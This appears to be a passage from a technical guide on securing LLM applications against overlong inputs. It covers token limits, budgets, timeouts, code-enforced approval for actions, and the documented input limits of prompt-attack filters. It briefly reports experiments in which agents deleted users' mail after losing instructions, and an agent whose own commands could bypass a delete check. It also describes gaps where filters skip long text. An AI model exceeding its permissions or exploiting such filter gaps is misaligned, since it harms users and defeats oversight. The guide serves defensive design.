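Counting the characters of the whole prompt and converting them at a fixed rate is better but can still fail. GitLab's *Code Suggestions API returns 500 error for payloads ≥100k characters*, an entry on the company's issue tracker, blames an outdated limit for rejecting requests of about 25,000 tokens, although the model accepted 200,000. It proposes this limit instead:

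200,000 × 80% × 4 characters per token = 640,000 characters

The 20% buffer is enough only if the text averages at least 3.2 characters per token. With Anthropic's newer tokenizer, which produces about 30% more tokens, 640,000 characters would come to about 208,000 tokens, more than the window holds. A character limit is still useful as a quick check before the tokenizer runs, but it can't replace the token count.

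### How much an error should reveal

From a good error message, users learn that their text was too long and what they can do about it, such as splitting the document. More detail helps developers. For example, a troubleshooting guide from RapidDev quotes an error from Claude's API in which 188,240 tokens of input plus 21,333 reserved for the answer exceeded a limit of 200,000. A developer can see that the request is 9,573 tokens over the limit and that reserving fewer tokens for the answer would fix it.

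Such totals can reveal the length of the system prompt. Hiding them gives limited protection, because developers publish most models' context windows and anyone who can send enough requests can find a limit by trial and error. A fixed allowance for the user's text, such as 60,000 tokens, avoids most of the problem. The operator can publish that number without revealing the system prompt's length, as long as the application always keeps that much space free.

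### Budgets and simultaneous requests

OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one user can send in a given time. For language models, the number of requests is a poor measure of load. Sixty requests contain 6,000 tokens if each is 100 tokens long, and 60 million if each is a million tokens long. The security company Indusface argues for quotas on total tokens, processing time or overall resource use. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages*, the company's chat plans have five-hour and weekly usage limits, and users who reach a limit see an error message showing when they can continue.

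Someone with many accounts can get around a per-user budget, so operators may also cap total spending. Anthropic lets customers set a spending limit, after which its API rejects their requests with a 400 error. An overlong prompt returns the same code, so the application has to read the error message to tell the two apart. A spending limit protects the operator's money, but an attacker who uses it up shuts out everyone else. A company with a free support chatbot could therefore reserve part of the budget for logged-in customers.

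A daily budget also doesn't limit how much a user can send at once. Four prompts of 131,072 tokens would fill the example server's cache memory. If the operator limits each account to 131,072 tokens in progress, one account can fill at most a quarter of that memory, but four accounts together can still fill it.

OWASP also recommends limiting the number of queued actions and designing services to keep some functions working under heavy load. For example, a chatbot might accept only short messages for a few minutes so that most people can still use it.

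### Timeouts and isolated processes

A fixed timeout may end long requests that are working normally. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code first attempts a request, it waits one extra second for a response per 32 KB of request size. A 4 MB request therefore gets about two extra minutes.

Automatic retries can multiply the computing time spent on an oversized input. Anthropic's official software library retries temporary failures twice by default, with increasing pauses. If each attempt timed out after 14 seconds of prefill, three attempts would use 42 seconds of computing time and produce no answer. A server should stop processing when the connection closes to avoid further waste. A retry can also make an agent repeat an action, so Claude Code doesn't resend a request if the connection fails after Claude has completed a tool call.

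Some inputs will still crash a program. An operator can limit the damage by running the tokenizer, the file reader and the model server as separate processes, each with its own memory limit and few permissions. If a long input crashes the tokenizer, a supervising program restarts it while the other processes keep running.

Retrying the same input after the restart could crash the process again, so the supervising program should give up on that input after one or two crashes and alert a developer.

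### Protected and repeated instructions

The admission rule leaves space for the operator's instructions. In Chen's tests, pinning those instructions prevented extra violations after compaction. Developers also train many models to prioritise system messages over user messages, which makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Pinned instructions may be hundreds of thousands of tokens away from the user's latest question, so some operators repeat the most important ones near the end of the prompt. Studies from 2026 partly support this. Models in *The Compliance Gap* followed a repeated instruction far more often than one given only in a tool description, but repetition did not prevent every deletion in the inbox experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

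A reminder should be short, because models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the list grows. With Claude 5.1 and later models, the API can reject a request if anything before the model's earlier thinking text has changed, such as the system prompt or an old message. An application can avoid this by adding the reminder to the newest message and leaving the old copies in place. A 50-token reminder repeated over 100 turns then takes up 5,000 tokens.

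### Permissions enforced by ordinary code

Suppose an email assistant may delete messages only after the user approves. The operator can write this rule in the prompt, but can also have an ordinary program enforce it. When the model outputs a request to delete 40 messages, the program checks a database for the user's approval of those 40. If it finds none, it shows the user the list and waits for approval.

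This still works when the model has lost the instruction, because truncation and compaction change the prompt but not the database or the program. If the model then asks to delete the whole inbox, the program will still wait for approval. In the inbox experiment, all 30 sessions that led to deletions after compaction would have stopped at a request for approval, provided the agent had no other way to delete mail.

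The agent must not be able to bypass the check. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent ran its own commands, so a check built into one "delete" tool might not have stopped it. A safer design gives the agent credentials that can read and label mail but not delete it, and keeps the deletion credentials in the program that requests approval. OWASP similarly recommends restricting a model's access to networks, internal services and APIs.

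Code is good at enforcing rules about actions, amounts and recipients, including company rules such as spending limits. In Chen's tests, violations of company rules rose most after compaction. Code can't easily enforce an instruction to be tactful, or judge whether a permitted email is a good idea. Human approval can also fail, because people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

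Some products use a second model, called a classifier, to judge actions that fixed rules don't cover, but the classifier has a context window too. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic's list of error messages includes one for a session transcript that exceeds the classifier's window. Another message appears when auto mode can't evaluate an action and blocks it. Blocking is safer than allowing the action, because otherwise a long session could disable the protection.

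### What an input filter has to cover

An input filter can check only the text it receives, so it must receive everything the model reads, including the user's message, the conversation history, retrieved documents, tool results, and text in files and images. Many filters accept much less text than the models they protect.

The table gives limits from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* and the November 2026 documentation for Model Armor, a filtering service from Google Cloud. The Microsoft figures come from an edition available in December 2025. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes the 2024 response to longer input.

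| Filter | Documented limit | Response to longer input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | Meta advises splitting the text and scanning every part |
| Microsoft, Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for the prompt, and another 10,000 for up to five documents | Error |
| Google Cloud, prompt attacks | 65,536 tokens | "Skipped", unless it has found a match |
| Google Cloud, sensitive data | About 130,000 tokens of English | "Skipped", unless it has found a match |
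| Google Cloud, harmful links | First 256 links | Leaves the rest unchecked |
| Google Cloud, files | 4 MB | Skips the file |

Google's token limit for detecting prompt attacks is one sixteenth of Gemini 4 Argon's context window. The limit has risen quickly from 2,000 tokens in June 2025, when Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that longer prompts reduced accuracy without causing an error. By August 2026, Google Cloud had raised the limit to 10,000 tokens and added the "skipped" result. It also offers a real-time streaming mode with no token limit.

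An application has to treat a filter result of "skipped" differently from "no match found". If it blocks only confirmed matches, it will pass long prompts to the model without a complete check. Results can also differ between filters, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens can be fully checked for sensitive data but get a "skipped" result for prompt attacks.

Splitting a long text brings every part of it within the filter's limit but increases false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless 512-token pieces, and the errors are independent. *The Great Gatsby* has about 141 pieces, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

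1 − 0.999¹⁴¹ ≈ 13%

For *War and Peace*, with about 1,700 pieces, the chance is 82%. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that filters that process long inputs in pieces can miss content they catch in short inputs.

The safest arrangement is a filter that can read as much text at once as the application accepts. If the filter can read less, the operator can lower the application's limit to match.

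An operator's settings can also leave text unchecked. AWS lets customers of its Bedrock Guardrails check only the user's input and leave out system instructions, search results and conversation history. AWS says that checking the system prompt could cause the filter to flag the operator's own instructions as an attack. Leaving out search results is riskier, because a stranger may have written them. The service reports how many characters it checked and the total, according to AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*. An operator can use these figures to look for unchecked text, after confirming with a test prompt which text the total includes.

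The application also needs a rule for when the filter is unavailable. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that Google's Vertex platform can continue without Model Armor if the filter is down, so a normal answer doesn't prove that the filter ran. According to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the AISIX gateway, which passes requests from applications to models, blocks a request by default if Microsoft's filter fails or times out. Blocking is safer, but it lets anyone who overloads the filter make the assistant unavailable.

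Long prompts make this kind of overload easier. Microsoft allowed 1,000 Prompt Shields requests every 10 seconds. At 10,000 characters per request, a million-token English prompt needs 400 requests, which would use up a customer's entire allowance for 4 seconds. AWS doubled its Bedrock Guardrails limit to 50 calls per second in February 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*, 2025).

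### Limits that block legitimate documents

Strict limits also block legitimate users. The *Input Length Limit Guardrail*, an add-on for websites built with Drupal, has a default limit of 5,000 characters, or roughly 750 to 1,000 words. That is enough for a question about opening hours but too little for most contracts. Operators can raise the limit, count tokens instead of characters, and choose whether to check the last message or the whole conversation. If they check only the last message, a long conversation can still overflow the context window.

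Matching the filter's limit has a drawback too, because users can submit less text. The example assistant has 84,000 tokens free for the user, enough for *The Great Gatsby* at 72,000. If the operator lowers the limit to 65,536 because the filter can't process more at once, the novel no longer fits.

The GitLab entry suggests cutting long requests to fit instead of returning an error. This would let more requests through, but users might not notice that the model received only part of their code. An application that shortens a text should tell the user which part it left out.

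A separate route for long documents avoids some of these problems. The application can keep a low limit in the chat box and accept larger files through an upload page. There, the user logs in, the filter has time to check the whole text, and the server processes it when it has spare capacity. Anthropic's API similarly accepts up to 256 MB in a batch of requests that can wait, twice its limit for an ordinary request. People with long documents wait longer for an answer, but they don't hold up other users.
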